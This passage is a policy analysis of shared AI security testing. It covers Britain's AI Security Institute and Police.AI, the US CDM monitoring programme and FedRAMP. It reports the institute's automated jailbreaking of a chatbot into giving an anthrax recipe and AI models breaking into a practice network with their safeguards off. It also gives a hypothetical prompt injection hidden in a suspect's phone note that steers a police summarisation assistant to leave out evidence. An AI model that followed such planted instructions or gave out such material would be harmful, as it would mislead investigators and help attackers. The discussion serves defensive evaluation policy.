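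Staff exchanges would pass on judgement that manuals don't contain. The federation recommends exchanges between an FFRDC and its sponsor. Here the sponsor would be Commerce, so the contract would have to extend them to the agencies whose systems the laboratory tests. A benefits agency employee might spend six months attacking systems at the laboratory, while one of its testers learned the agency's claims software. But the employee might return with skills worth more than the agency can pay, and leave for the contractor. A clause barring the laboratory from recruiting exchange staff for two years would help, but AI companies could still hire them.

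The contract should judge training by whether agency staff can test a system themselves, because an operator can easily run a course and record attendance without teaching them to do so. Staff would retest an updated system without help, while the operator tests it separately. If the staff miss serious weaknesses that the operator finds, the training would continue, and the agency would withhold part of the operator's fee until it is complete.

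The operator still has a reason to hand over testing slowly, since it loses a customer whenever an agency learns to test its own systems. The sponsor could offset this by guaranteeing money for research into new attacks, which would keep the laboratory's best people doing the work they joined to do. The agreement also has to include a plan for any earnings the FFRDC has kept in reserve. Some of that money could pay for a few months in which both the laboratory and the agency run the tests.

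The agreement also needs to set the timetable. Agencies budget about a year and a half ahead, so a sponsor that waited until the review before renewal could easily decide too late. It would then have to extend the contract because nobody else had the money for the testing.

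## Britain's AI Security Institute and its national body for police AI

Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests the most powerful models for government as a whole. The people who know how its tests work are government staff rather than contractors. A newer body, Police.AI, tests tools for the 43 separate police forces of England and Wales, which each decide which ones to use.

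### The institute's money, staff and access

The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023. That year Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalls that the speed of AI's progress had surprised even them, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Star. In November 2023 he announced the institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

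DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". At 2.5 percent inflation, the £60 million for 2029/30 would be worth about £56 million in 2026/27 prices. DSIT also calls its figures a guide and says it may move money away from research that performs poorly. The institute can still plan several years ahead, unlike the US Commerce centre, which has an allocation of up to $10 million for a single year.

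In October 2026 the government went beyond maintaining the institute's current operations and promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over the three full years left in DSIT's plan, that would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year.

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. Those below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. A hundred people on the maximum salary would cost £14.5 million before pensions and overheads, less than a quarter of the annual budget. The rest must cover managers, policy staff, research and computing, though the institute also has priority access to national supercomputers. It has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

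Many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some of them call a government "tour of duty", The Star reports. This weakens the Federation of American Scientists' argument that the US government needs a contractor to get around its pay limits. The British pay ceiling is close to what a senior American civil servant can earn, yet the institute has recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But people on a tour of duty eventually leave, so the institute has to keep finding replacements.

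Developers give the institute their models before release. In April 2026, it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because it might find and exploit security flaws. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

The institute says it gets privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but The Star reports that its researchers do not receive information about how leading models are trained. Both could be true, since a company might explain how a safeguard works without sharing its training data. Without that data, testers would struggle to detect data poisoning.

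The institute's red team automates some of its work. When a chatbot refused to help make anthrax, the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. It has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports weaknesses to the developers so they can fix them.

### The Zero Energy test

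The institute's latest published evaluation tests whether a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. It uses a cyber range, a practice network that testers can attack without harming anyone.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an earlier range that simulated a small and weakly defended company. That range is probably the exercise The Star describes as a 32-step attack that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on cyber defence.

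The hardest test so far is Zero Energy, described in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. The lack of a planted route makes the test more realistic, but until a model first succeeded, failures were hard to interpret because there might have been no route to find.

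OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute used for comparison, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours, according to the title of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

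Although 12 attempts is a small sample, the model's true success rate on this network is probably above 78 percent. If attempts are independent, a model with a 78 percent success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20. The rate may be much lower on a network with a different layout.

The institute ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers should not be able to repeat the attack easily. That protection may not last long, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to strip out its safeguards. The institute also found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap stays the same, defenders have only months to prepare for attackers with a model as capable as Astra.

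Zero Energy is also close to the end of its useful life. When two models pass every time, the test can no longer show which is better or how much the next model improves on them. The institute went from its first completed range to its hardest one in about eight months, and now it needs another. A laboratory that doesn't keep renewing its tests will soon be measuring old abilities.

### How results reach government

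The NCSC helps to design the tests, so it knows what they measure before the results are reported. It responded to the Zero Energy results on 1 December, the same day the institute published them. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in AI changes the risks for every organisation, and Constantin reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now. A department can follow this advice without understanding the test behind it.

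The institute can also contact the prime minister directly. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November, and the government published their letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham called for an international agreement through the G-20 in 2027. Jade Leung, the institute's vice-chair, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

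The Star reports that the institute keeps much of its research from the public and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. A department that isn't among them may have to rely on the NCSC's general advice.

General advice helps against an outside attacker. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. Zero Energy measures that kind of threat, in which the attacker uses AI. Like the NSA's benchmark, it does not measure how easily someone could hijack a department's own agent.

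The institute lists its work as testing leading models, informing policymakers and researching ways to make AI safer. It does not routinely test each department's deployed systems, but it publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which a department with its own testers could use.

A recent UK government trial suggests that a central search can find many security flaws across departments. The trial used AI to search the IT systems of 18 departments and found more than 1,300 flaws, an average of about 72 each, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026). It did not search the departments' AI systems.

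The institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or order a company to fix a weakness. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If the government let the institute block releases, companies might share less with it voluntarily, and the law would then have to guarantee access as well.

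### What the larger budget has bought

The institute's budget alone does not explain its access to models, since several leading developers also give early access to the much smaller US centre. Sunak's early contact with the companies probably helped, as did the skill of the people he recruited, who give developers useful bug reports in return.

The funding has more clearly given the institute staff, speed and continuity. The institute could assess Mythos within days, build successive cyber ranges during the year and still research persuasion and biological weapons. It has also kept publishing results, while the US centre has stopped. Funding helps with this because staff have to write the public versions, but political support matters at least as much.

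Departments still have no testing service, more because of the institute's mission than its resources. At the hypothetical American costs used earlier, £60 million (about $80 million) would cover a central laboratory's fixed costs and about 870 system tests a year. The institute would need extra money to take on that work, because its staff are busy with advanced models. The government could have spent part of the extra £120 million on such a service, but increasing the budget will not lead to one unless somebody asks for it.

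### Police.AI, one centre for 43 forces

Police.AI is closer to a shared laboratory for users. The Home Office, the interior ministry, describes its role in a factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). Until recently, forces in England and Wales mostly paid for AI from their core budgets and had to assess it themselves. The Home Office argues that a national team should do some of this work once, because otherwise each force would repeat it, or not do it at all if short of money or staff. It gives the example of checking the accuracy of a model used in several software packages.

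The centre launched on 10 June 2026 with about 50 staff and a budget of £75 million over three years, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council release *New AI centre to free up frontline time*. That averages £25 million a year, or about £580,000 per force. If the Home Office had divided the staff among the forces, each would have received little more than one person.

Larger figures in the press cover a wider programme. The factsheet shows that £115 million pays for the centre as well as redaction software, office automation, help with non-emergency calls and 40 facial recognition units, although an early announcement, Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026), attributed the whole sum to the centre. A further £26 million for a national facial recognition system brings the total to £141 million.

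The centre's legal basis is section 57 of the Police Act 1996, which lets the Home Secretary fund organisations, facilities and services that promote the "efficiency and effectiveness of the police". The Home Office uses this power to give a grant to the College of Policing, the professional body that hosts the centre. The grant agreement sets the centre's objectives each year. Setting up the centre therefore needed no new law, but a later Home Secretary could end or redirect it without one.

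Its AI Lab tests and compares commercial and open-source models for police work and adapts them to British conditions. It also runs a sandbox, a separate environment where police can try a model on data before using it in operations. Another team helps forces adopt the tools, partly by funding set-up and training, and works with BlueLight Commercial, a police purchasing body, on national contracts.

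| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Test a tool's accuracy and usefulness for policing | Police.AI |
| Assess its cyber and information security | Police Digital Service |
| Negotiate national purchases | BlueLight Commercial, with Police.AI |
| Pay set-up and training costs | The force, with help from Police.AI |
| Host and run the tool | Usually the force |
| Decide whether using it is ethical and worthwhile | The force's chief officer |
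| Act on its output | The force |
| Explain its use in a public registry | The force, through a registry run by Police.AI |

The chief officer must also make sure the force follows equality and data protection law. For now, chief officers answer to locally elected police and crime commissioners, whose posts the government plans to abolish and replace.

Police.AI has a laboratory and will test models, but it will not do security assessments, because the Police Digital Service already does them. The Home Office funds that service, and police forces contribute through subscriptions. If the subscription is a flat fee, a force that has already paid has no financial reason to skip an extra assessment, as it would if it paid per test.

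The division makes sense for ordinary IT security but could leave some AI risks untested. One of Police.AI's first priorities is an assistant that prepares case files. Suppose a suspect's phone contains a note with hidden text that tells the assistant to leave certain messages out of its summary. The AI Lab might measure how well the assistant summarises normal phone records, and the Police Digital Service might check who can log in and where the data goes. Both could do their jobs without testing the assistant on the malicious note. The two bodies need to agree who will run that test before a force starts using the assistant.

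The AI Lab is also supposed to exchange knowledge with the AI Security Institute. The institute could find a way to hijack a model, the AI Lab could try it on policing tools that use the model, and a police force could check whether its permissions and procedures would contain the damage. Outside policing and a few other fields, such as defence and justice, departments have no equivalent national body between the institute and their own staff.

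The Home Office wants to move Police.AI into a future National Police Service, which would also absorb bodies such as the National Crime Agency, according to *Police.AI*, a commentary from the defence and security think tank RUSI. Police.AI does not plan to hand testing over to individual forces. Its three years of funding from spring 2026 would run out in spring 2029, and the new service needs legislation first. If Parliament is slow, the centre will need another grant to cover the time before the move.

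The centre helps forces with the initial expense, but they then take over some costs and have to run most tools themselves. An older Home Office programme for automating office work spent £10.1 million helping 27 forces, about £374,000 each. It now aims to make the technology "self-sustaining" in every force by the end of the Parliament. A force considering a subsidised AI tool should work out its yearly cost, including retests after updates, before accepting the set-up money.

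### The case for a stronger central body

Sam Relins and Daniel Birks, researchers at the University of Leeds, think policing needs a much more powerful body than Police.AI. Their argument in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) starts from the difference between narrow AI, built for one task, and general-purpose AI, which can attempt anything a user describes in words.

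Developers of a narrow tool have to address some safety questions as they build it. To train a face-matching system, they have to define a correct match, gather labelled examples and measure errors. They can then check whether the errors affect one ethnic group more than others. Since other face-matching systems do the same job, evidence from one helps people judge the next.

A police force can put a general-purpose model to a new use by writing a prompt, without first defining success. For much of this work, there is no agreed definition. For example, a summary of a witness statement can contain only true sentences and still mislead by leaving out an important fact. An officer checking the summary would have to read the whole statement to find the omission, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

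Relins and Birks conclude that police should prefer narrow tools where they can, and stop using general-purpose models in operations until there is enough evidence about specific uses. A national body would gather that evidence and decide when there was enough. They say it would need to bring experts together, because too few people can design these evaluations to spread them across dozens of forces. It would also need independence from vendors, police and government, and the power to refuse or suspend a tool, including after a model update.

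Their last condition is transparency. If a single body employs most of the experts, hardly anyone outside it will be able to tell when it is wrong. They therefore want it to publish its methods, findings and reasoning in enough detail for researchers, journalists and civil society groups to challenge them.

Police.AI partly meets the first condition because it pools expertise. It has no power to refuse a tool, and it is not independent of the government's plans for AI. The Home Office sets its objectives and wants rapid adoption. According to the launch announcement, reposted by Neighbourhood Watch, the government expects AI to free up 6 million hours of police time a year by 2028, equivalent to 3,000 extra officers. Staff who find a popular tool unreliable will have to report this to people who have already promised those time savings.

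The planned public registry would make police use of AI somewhat more transparent. It will explain what each tool does, why police use it, its risks and how the force reduces them. The Home Office expects the registry to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, so forces could withhold some details. Relins and Birks ask for much more than a description of safeguards. An outside researcher would need to know how the AI Lab tested a tool and how often the tool failed.

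Their argument needs some adjustment for security testing because it concerns accuracy, bias, explanation and accountability, where people may disagree about what counts as a good answer. An attack often has a clearer outcome. For example, a log can show whether the assistant sent the file to a stranger. The lack of an agreed standard is therefore less of an obstacle to red-teaming than to judging summaries, but the shortage of experts is just as serious for both.

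### Why forces still need a say

The main objection to a powerful central body is that each force knows its own data and remains answerable for using it. Local staff know which records are out of date, what abbreviations officers use, and whether staff in a busy control room read the whole summary. A central team could approve an assistant after testing it on tidy files, and the assistant could then fail on one force's scanned notebooks.

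Some of the best support for this objection comes from Relins and Birks, who say that findings about general-purpose AI transfer poorly from one setting to another and that each deployment has to generate its own evidence. If they are right, a body in London cannot settle the matter for all 43 forces with one test. It would have to test in many places or rely on forces to do some of the testing.

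They would reply that most forces cannot scrutinise a vendor's claims at all today. That is a strong argument against leaving testing entirely to forces, because knowing a set of records well does not teach anyone how to hide an attack in them. The argument is weaker against a shared arrangement, in which specialists design the tests and local staff supply realistic files, explain how people use the tool and watch for problems afterwards. Specialists and local staff can already do this together in the sandbox.

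Giving a national body the power to approve tools can also make it unclear who is to blame when one fails. If the body authorised a case-file assistant that then left out evidence helpful to the defence, the chief officer could say that the experts had cleared it, and the experts could reply that the force had used it badly. One solution is to give the national body the power to block a tool that fails its tests, but not to require a force to use one that passes. The chief officer would still have to decide whether the tool suited the force, and would answer for that decision.

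## Federal network monitoring: central purchase, then agency payment

The Home Office is helping police forces set up AI tools but leaving them to pay some of the running costs. The US government has taken this approach to cybersecurity for more than a decade. Under the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme (CDM), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) buys security tools for other agencies and has contractors install them, then expects most agencies to pay for maintenance. CDM does not test AI, but auditors have examined it several times, and their reports show what can happen when central funding ends.

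### What the programme installs

CDM starts with an inventory, because an agency cannot protect devices it does not know about. Scanners look for every device on the agency's network. Other tools list the software on each device, check its settings against a secure standard and look for known flaws. These four functions make up asset management, the first of CDM's four areas. The others are user access, network security and data protection.

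The tools send what they find to a collection point, which compares it with what should be on the agency's network. An unauthorised laptop or an outdated program then appears on the agency's dashboard. A federal dashboard gives CISA, the part of DHS that manages CDM, a summary for all agencies. Matt House, who runs the programme, said the government learned it needed this common view after the SolarWinds breach, which compromised at least nine agencies (Starks, 2026, *What's next for CISA's CDM program*).

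CISA sets the technical requirements and handles the contracts jointly with GSA. Contractors known as integrators, such as CACI and Booz Allen Hamilton, install and configure the tools. Each agency must then operate and maintain the tools that collect its data. In January 2020 DHS estimated that CDM would cost $10.9 billion through 2031, including the agencies' share, according to GAO's *DHS and Selected Agencies Need to Address Shortcomings* (2020).

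### Who pays, and when

OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) sets the payment rule. A White House list of OMB memoranda that runs to June 2026 shows no later version. When CISA buys a tool to meet a CDM requirement, it pays for the licence and maintenance in the contract's base year, and for maintenance in the first option year, which is the first year the government can add to the contract. Large agencies pay for everything else.

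Suppose a tool's licence costs $1 million a year and its maintenance costs $200,000 a year, and running it takes two of the agency's own staff, at $200,000 each. These figures are invented.

| Year starting | CISA pays | Agency pays for the tool | Agency pays for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2028 (base year) | $1.2 million | $0 | $400,000 |
| October 2029 (first option year) | $200,000 | $1 million | $400,000 |
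| October 2030 onward | $0 | $1.2 million | $400,000 |

Over five years, CISA would pay $1.4 million of the $8 million total. The agency using the tool would take over most of its cost after only one year, although with a perpetual licence its first bill would not come until the third year.

Agencies start budgeting about a year and a half ahead, so this one would have to request money in spring 2028 to renew the tool in October 2029. The tool would not arrive until six months after that request, so the agency would be asking Congress to fund the renewal before its staff had used it.

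OMB tries to make agencies plan for this by requiring each one to show CDM as a separate line in its annual budget documents, including its budget justification to Congress where applicable. Each agency should also work with OMB on a spending plan that covers money and staff time, and build CDM into later budgets. A separate line makes the cost harder to overlook, but OMB's instruction provides no funding.

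OMB's *Fiscal Year 2019-2020 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2019) already had the same payment sequence and planning rules, so agencies have had years to get used to them.

Agencies and the centre have long disputed who is responsible for making CDM work. In October 2018 Mick Mulvaney, then head of OMB, told agencies that they were "solely responsible" for their cybersecurity, according to FCW's *OMB to agencies* (2018). The 2019 guidance repeated the phrase, but the 2025 version dropped "solely". The newer wording is fairer because an agency has limited control over a contractor that CISA and GSA manage.

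An agency that prefers another tool can buy it outside the programme, but its security chief must first send a justification to CISA and OMB for their agreement. The agency must repeat this for each contract period. It still has to send the required data to the federal dashboard.

### Small agencies can stay on central funding

Under the 2025 guidance, CISA covers all CDM costs for a small agency that cannot pay them, provided that OMB and CISA approve a written justification. The guidance sets no end date for this support. The funding paragraph in the 2019 version had no such exception.

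For these agencies, CDM can therefore be a permanent central service with no financial hand-over. This makes sense, since the monitoring might simply stop if a small agency had to pay for it.

CISA also offers some security functions as a service, so customers do not have to run the underlying platform themselves. One is a cloud platform that agencies can use to analyse threats and respond to incidents. Starks reports that CISA has a three-year plan to expand it, with more staff and training. A service like this still depends on central funding, but the skilled staff and the platform are in the same place.

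### GAO's review of three agencies

For its August 2020 report, GAO sorted 27 agencies into three groups of nine by the number of devices on their networks. From each group it chose the agency that had got furthest in acquiring CDM tools. Two of these were large departments, and within each GAO chose one component in much the same way. The final selection was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. GAO acknowledges that three agencies cannot represent the whole government, but the selection probably favoured the programme because GAO picked agencies that already had the tools.

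GAO checked how each agency had configured and used the tools for the four asset management functions.

| Function | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | All three updated their inventories automatically and found devices they had not known about | Some devices had several identifiers, and no agency had linked all its devices to the systems they support |
| Software | The FAA and the Indian Health Service had working inventories | The contractor's tools made the Small Business Administration's devices crash |
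| Settings | All three scanned on a regular schedule | None consistently checked settings against both the federal standard and its own approved exceptions |
| Known flaws | All three scanned on a regular schedule and recorded when they first found a flaw | None recorded when it had fixed the flaw |

The hardware failures mattered most because the other functions depend on the hardware inventory. In one part of one agency's network, about 40 percent of devices had at least two identifiers. If 400 of a network's 1,000 devices appear twice, the dashboard shows 1,400 devices, and a single flaw on a duplicated device may look like two. CISA's programme office held the contractors ultimately responsible for the data. DHS knew about the duplicates and issued guidance in March 2019, but the problem remained in April 2020.

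Other failures had more to do with the agencies. The Indian Health Service knew which systems its hardware supported, but its records were in the wrong format for the tools, and it lacked the staff to re-enter them by hand. It also lacked storage for records of repaired flaws.

The FAA had documented its own exceptions to the federal settings for only three of its 19 operating systems. It was retiring some of the others, and its staff considered documenting the rest a low priority because DHS calculated the agency's risk score from the federal standard alone.

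None of the three agencies used its CDM dashboard to make security decisions. The FAA did not trust the data, the Small Business Administration preferred its cloud tools, and the Indian Health Service used the individual CDM tools directly. By then, DHS had ordered completely new dashboards because of widespread problems with the old ones.

### Did agencies keep paying?

The evidence suggests that large agencies have mostly kept CDM running, often with difficulty. Neither of GAO's two reviews gives the number of agencies that renewed every licence, asked for more central money or gave up a tool.

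GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025), the best recent source, surveyed the 23 large civilian agencies. Fifteen reported trouble with the continuing cost of operating and maintaining CDM, and 13 of the 23 mentioned rising costs. Agencies had trouble taking over the funding of tools and explaining CDM to budget staff who did not understand the technical details.

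Some licences also came up for renewal at the wrong point in the budget cycle. Suppose a licence expires on 31 October, while a stopgap law limits the agency to last year's budget. If CISA paid for the licence last year, that budget has no money for it, and the agency may have to take the money from other security work.

The Indian Health Service's licence for its vulnerability scanner ran out in about June 2019, and the agency did not get a new one until October. In the meantime, it could not update the scanner to find newly discovered flaws. A shortage of money is a plausible explanation, because October is the first month of the federal fiscal year, but GAO does not give the reason and it might have been slow paperwork.

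CISA also expected some agencies to run short of money. Its plan for this risk included going to OMB when an agency said it could not afford the licences it needed to keep using its tools. This looks like a way to ask for help, though GAO does not report how often agencies used it or whether OMB found them any money. CISA had not fully resolved the risk by May 2020.

DHS itself is the clearest example of an agency dropping tools. *DHS Has Made Limited Progress Implementing the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation Program* (2021), a report by the department's inspector general, examines how DHS installed CDM on its own networks. DHS spent more than $180 million on this work between 2013 and 2020.

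At first DHS wanted all its components to use the same tools, which should have made data easier to combine and licences cheaper. Many components preferred the tools they already had, and headquarters could not make them switch. The first dashboard crashed shortly after deployment, and DHS could neither find the cause nor recover the dashboard. By then the dashboard contract, originally worth $29 million, had cost $38 million.

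DHS abandoned common tools in May 2019 and let components choose their own, but it set no deadline for replacing the old ones. Some components removed the tools headquarters had supplied, and by August 2020 some still had no replacement. The inspector general attributes this gap to the missing deadline rather than price. A component could therefore lose its monitoring even though DHS had a new contractor and a six-year contract worth $408 million.

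The inspector general also found security flaws in CDM's own servers and databases, partly because DHS had not made clear who should install security updates. Headquarters was responsible for the programme, the contractor for the technical work and the components for the networks, so each had some reason to think that another should install the updates.

### Results and funding up to 2026

By 2025, CDM was working better than GAO's first review might have suggested. GAO concluded that it was meeting two of its four goals: reducing agencies' exposure to known weaknesses and improving their response to incidents. Officials at 22 of the 23 large agencies said CDM had helped reduce their exposure, and 14 said it had improved their response. This evidence is mainly user opinion, since GAO did not compare the number of successful attacks with and without CDM.

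The programme was only partly meeting its goals of giving government a clear view of its security and simplifying security reports. The network security and data protection areas were still incomplete at 21 agencies. Seven agencies had to correct CDM data by hand for their reports, and three of those had to do it every time.

Sixteen agencies also still reported problems with their hardware inventories, such as counting a device twice, although DHS had carried out all six of GAO's 2020 recommendations, including the one on unique identifiers. Agencies keep adding, replacing and renaming devices, so their inventories need repeated correction. GAO asked CISA to set milestones for improving data, but DHS replied that this was daily upkeep rather than a project with milestones. DHS is right that the work is ongoing, but without targets it is hard to tell whether the upkeep is good enough.

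MeriTalk's *CISA's CDM Chief Cites Major Progress in EDR Deployment* reports House's statement that the programme has since finished helping agencies deploy endpoint detection, which watches laptops and servers for signs of an attack. Deployment does not guarantee that agencies will keep paying for the software or that anyone will respond to its alerts. CISA also wanted direct access to these tools, but in March 2025 it had full access at only five large agencies and partial access at another five, and it cannot force the rest to connect.

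For fiscal 2026, CDM had about $303 million in procurement money that it could commit over three years. The president's request for 2027 would cut CISA as a whole by $386 million and 867 positions, leaving it with 2,865 employees, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Congress has not yet passed a full-year budget. A smaller CISA could make the CDM programme office less receptive when agencies raise problems. Of the 21 agencies that answered a question about this, 19 were at least somewhat satisfied with how receptive the office was.

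CISA told GAO that its funding model could make tools hard to sustain and that it planned to centralise more purchases. In August 2026 it was considering a single contract for cybersecurity software, with estimated purchases of $600 million a year, according to SC Media's *CISA explores single contract for cybersecurity software purchases* (2026). Agencies had asked CISA to negotiate prices for all of them and to match renewal dates to the budget year. One large contract could help with both, but it would not by itself settle who pays for renewals.

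Mike Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, also wants agencies to pool their demand, but he warned against choosing a set of capabilities and leaving it unchanged for ten years, Starks reports. CDM has already had this problem. Freedman and Holopainen (2026) point out in *Federal Cybersecurity Has Changed, CDM Must Change with It* that most large agencies ran a local data centre in 2013. They now use at least two or three clouds and several hundred online software subscriptions, and no single office has a full list of the subscriptions. Five of the large agencies told GAO that CDM did not help them at all to manage what they kept in the cloud.

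### Why installation was not enough

CISA could buy a scanner for an agency and have it running within the contract's first year. But the agency had to find the staff to use it and make room in its own budget for the next licence. The contract determined the hand-over date, regardless of whether the agency was ready.

All eight agencies that GAO interviewed for its 2020 report had underestimated, or not fully planned for, the staff time and resources they would need. Officials at one agency had not known that their own staff, not the contractor, would have to install the new hardware. In the invented example, the agency spends $400,000 on salaries even in the free year, and if it has to hire those staff, recruiting may take much of that year.

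Contractors did not reliably fill the gap. Five of the eight agencies said the first contractor staff were highly skilled but their replacements sometimes were not, which led to missed deadlines at one agency. Five agencies also had no direct oversight of the contractor's work and had to take problems to CISA's programme office. By 2025, turnover at CISA or the contractors was a problem for 12 of the 23 large agencies, and one complained that it had to train the contractor's new staff in its procedures.

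Some of the knowledge CDM required could only come from the agencies. A scanner can find a server, but someone at the agency has to know whether it supports payroll or air traffic control. By November 2019, seven of the eight agencies had ordered extra work from their contractors to fit CDM to their networks.

### How far the comparison with AI testing goes

A shared AI laboratory could easily repeat CDM's financial problem. Suppose the laboratory gave the benefits agency a collection of prompt injections, software to run them and a free year of testing. The agency would have to request money for the second year before it saw any results. It would also need someone who knew which files the AI agent should open, as the Indian Health Service needed someone to match its hardware to its systems.

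The FAA's experience with its risk score would also be relevant if a laboratory ranked agencies by how well their models did on a standard hijacking test. Agencies would then have a reason to improve their scores and neglect their own permissions and data.

The comparison is much weaker for updates. A scanner's supplier adds newly discovered flaws to a file that every customer can download, so an agency that renews its licence also gets much of the new research. An agency with a fixed set of AI attacks gets no such updates, and the Commerce centre's hijacking experiment showed that an old set can make a new model look far safer than it is.

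An agency could subscribe to a feed of new attacks, but somebody would still have to invent them. If a central laboratory handed over all its work and closed, each agency would need its own attack researchers or a supplier that employed some. CDM did not have this problem because it bought commercial products whose makers already did the research.

Labour also makes up a larger share of the cost of testing an AI system than of running a scanner. CISA's year of free licences covers a large share of what a scanner costs. But the software for testing an AI agent may be free, as AgentDojo and Britain's Inspect are, and most of the money goes on testers' time, so a subsidy modelled on CDM's would pay for the cheapest part.

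OMB requires agencies to report at least 90 percent of their government-supplied equipment through CDM, and CISA sends OMB monthly data on each agency's progress, so CISA has a chance of noticing if an agency's tools stop sending data. AI testing would need a similar requirement, because an AI agent keeps answering claimants even if testing stops. A central office would notice the lapse only if agencies had to report when they last tested each system and which version of the model they used.

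## FedRAMP: one security review reused by many agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) gives many agencies the same security review, much as CDM gives them the same tools. It covers cloud services, which run in a company's data centres and reach customers over the internet, as many AI models do. OMB set up the programme in 2011, and GSA, which runs it, calls the shared approach "do once, use many times". Before then, each agency vetted cloud services for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirement differently, according to ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (2026).

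### The older process, step by step

Suppose a company wants to sell agencies a service that transcribes phone calls. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) sets out the steps it would have followed before the recent reforms:

1. The company looks for a government body to review its service. It can apply to the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, DHS and GSA, or find a single agency to act as its sponsor. The board picks services partly by how widely agencies already use them.
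2. The company writes a security plan and hires an independent assessor. The assessor tests the service's safeguards and reports the results, and the company adds a schedule for dealing with the weaknesses.
3. The board or the sponsor reviews these documents, questions the company and the assessor, and decides whether to approve the service. If a sponsor grants its approval, called an authority to operate, FedRAMP's office makes a final check and lists the service as authorised.
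4. A second agency reads the same documents and issues its own authority to operate. It does not need a new assessment, but it remains responsible for its decision.
5. Assessors repeat checks periodically, and the company reports security incidents. It has to ask for approval before it makes a significant change to the service.

The company pays the assessor, the sponsor pays its own reviewers, and GSA pays for the central office. Eight companies gave GAO cost estimates of $300,000 to $3.7 million for getting a service authorised, though some left out their own labour. A shared AI laboratory could also charge developers for tests, which would save agencies money but create the same conflict of interest as vendor fees at MITRE's laboratory.

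### Why a queue formed

FedRAMP (2025) says it began fiscal 2025 "in crisis". Nearly 90 services were waiting for a final decision, and FedRAMP planned to complete only 50 that year. At that rate, clearing the queue would have taken almost two years even if nobody else had applied, and 77 more services entered the traditional process during the year. Final decisions were taking over a year, and sometimes almost two. The joint board had shut down unexpectedly for nearly a year. In 13 years, only a little more than 350 services had completed the process.

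Updates also had to wait for approval. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained in 2023 that approving a significant change took four to 12 months. A few overworked agency security teams handled these requests, so a delay at one agency could keep a new feature from every other agency using the service.

An AI laboratory would face the same difficulty sooner, because developers release new models often. If test results take a year to arrive, the agency may have already stopped using the model.

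### Why agencies did not want to go first

The Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that it had spent about $380,000 on each of the 27 services it sponsored from 2020 to 2022. The Treasury's estimates ranged from $205,000 to $706,000, while the Small Business Administration put its cost at about $18,000 per service. The agencies counted different things, so these figures don't show which agency was most efficient.

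Suppose ten agencies want the transcription service. Sponsoring it costs $380,000, and reviewing the finished documents costs each later user $40,000, an invented figure.

| Arrangement | First agency pays | Each other agency pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate reviews | $380,000 | $380,000 | $3.8 million |
| One sponsor, nine later users | $380,000 | $40,000 | $740,000 |
| Ten agencies split the shared cost | $74,000 | $74,000 | $740,000 |

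Sharing the review saves government about $3.1 million. But if the service is worth $300,000 to each agency, a sponsor loses $80,000 and a later user gains $260,000. Each agency would therefore prefer that another sponsor it, and possibly none will, although the service is worth $3 million to the ten agencies together. If it were worth $500,000 to each, an agency would gain by sponsoring it, but would still gain more by waiting for another to do so.

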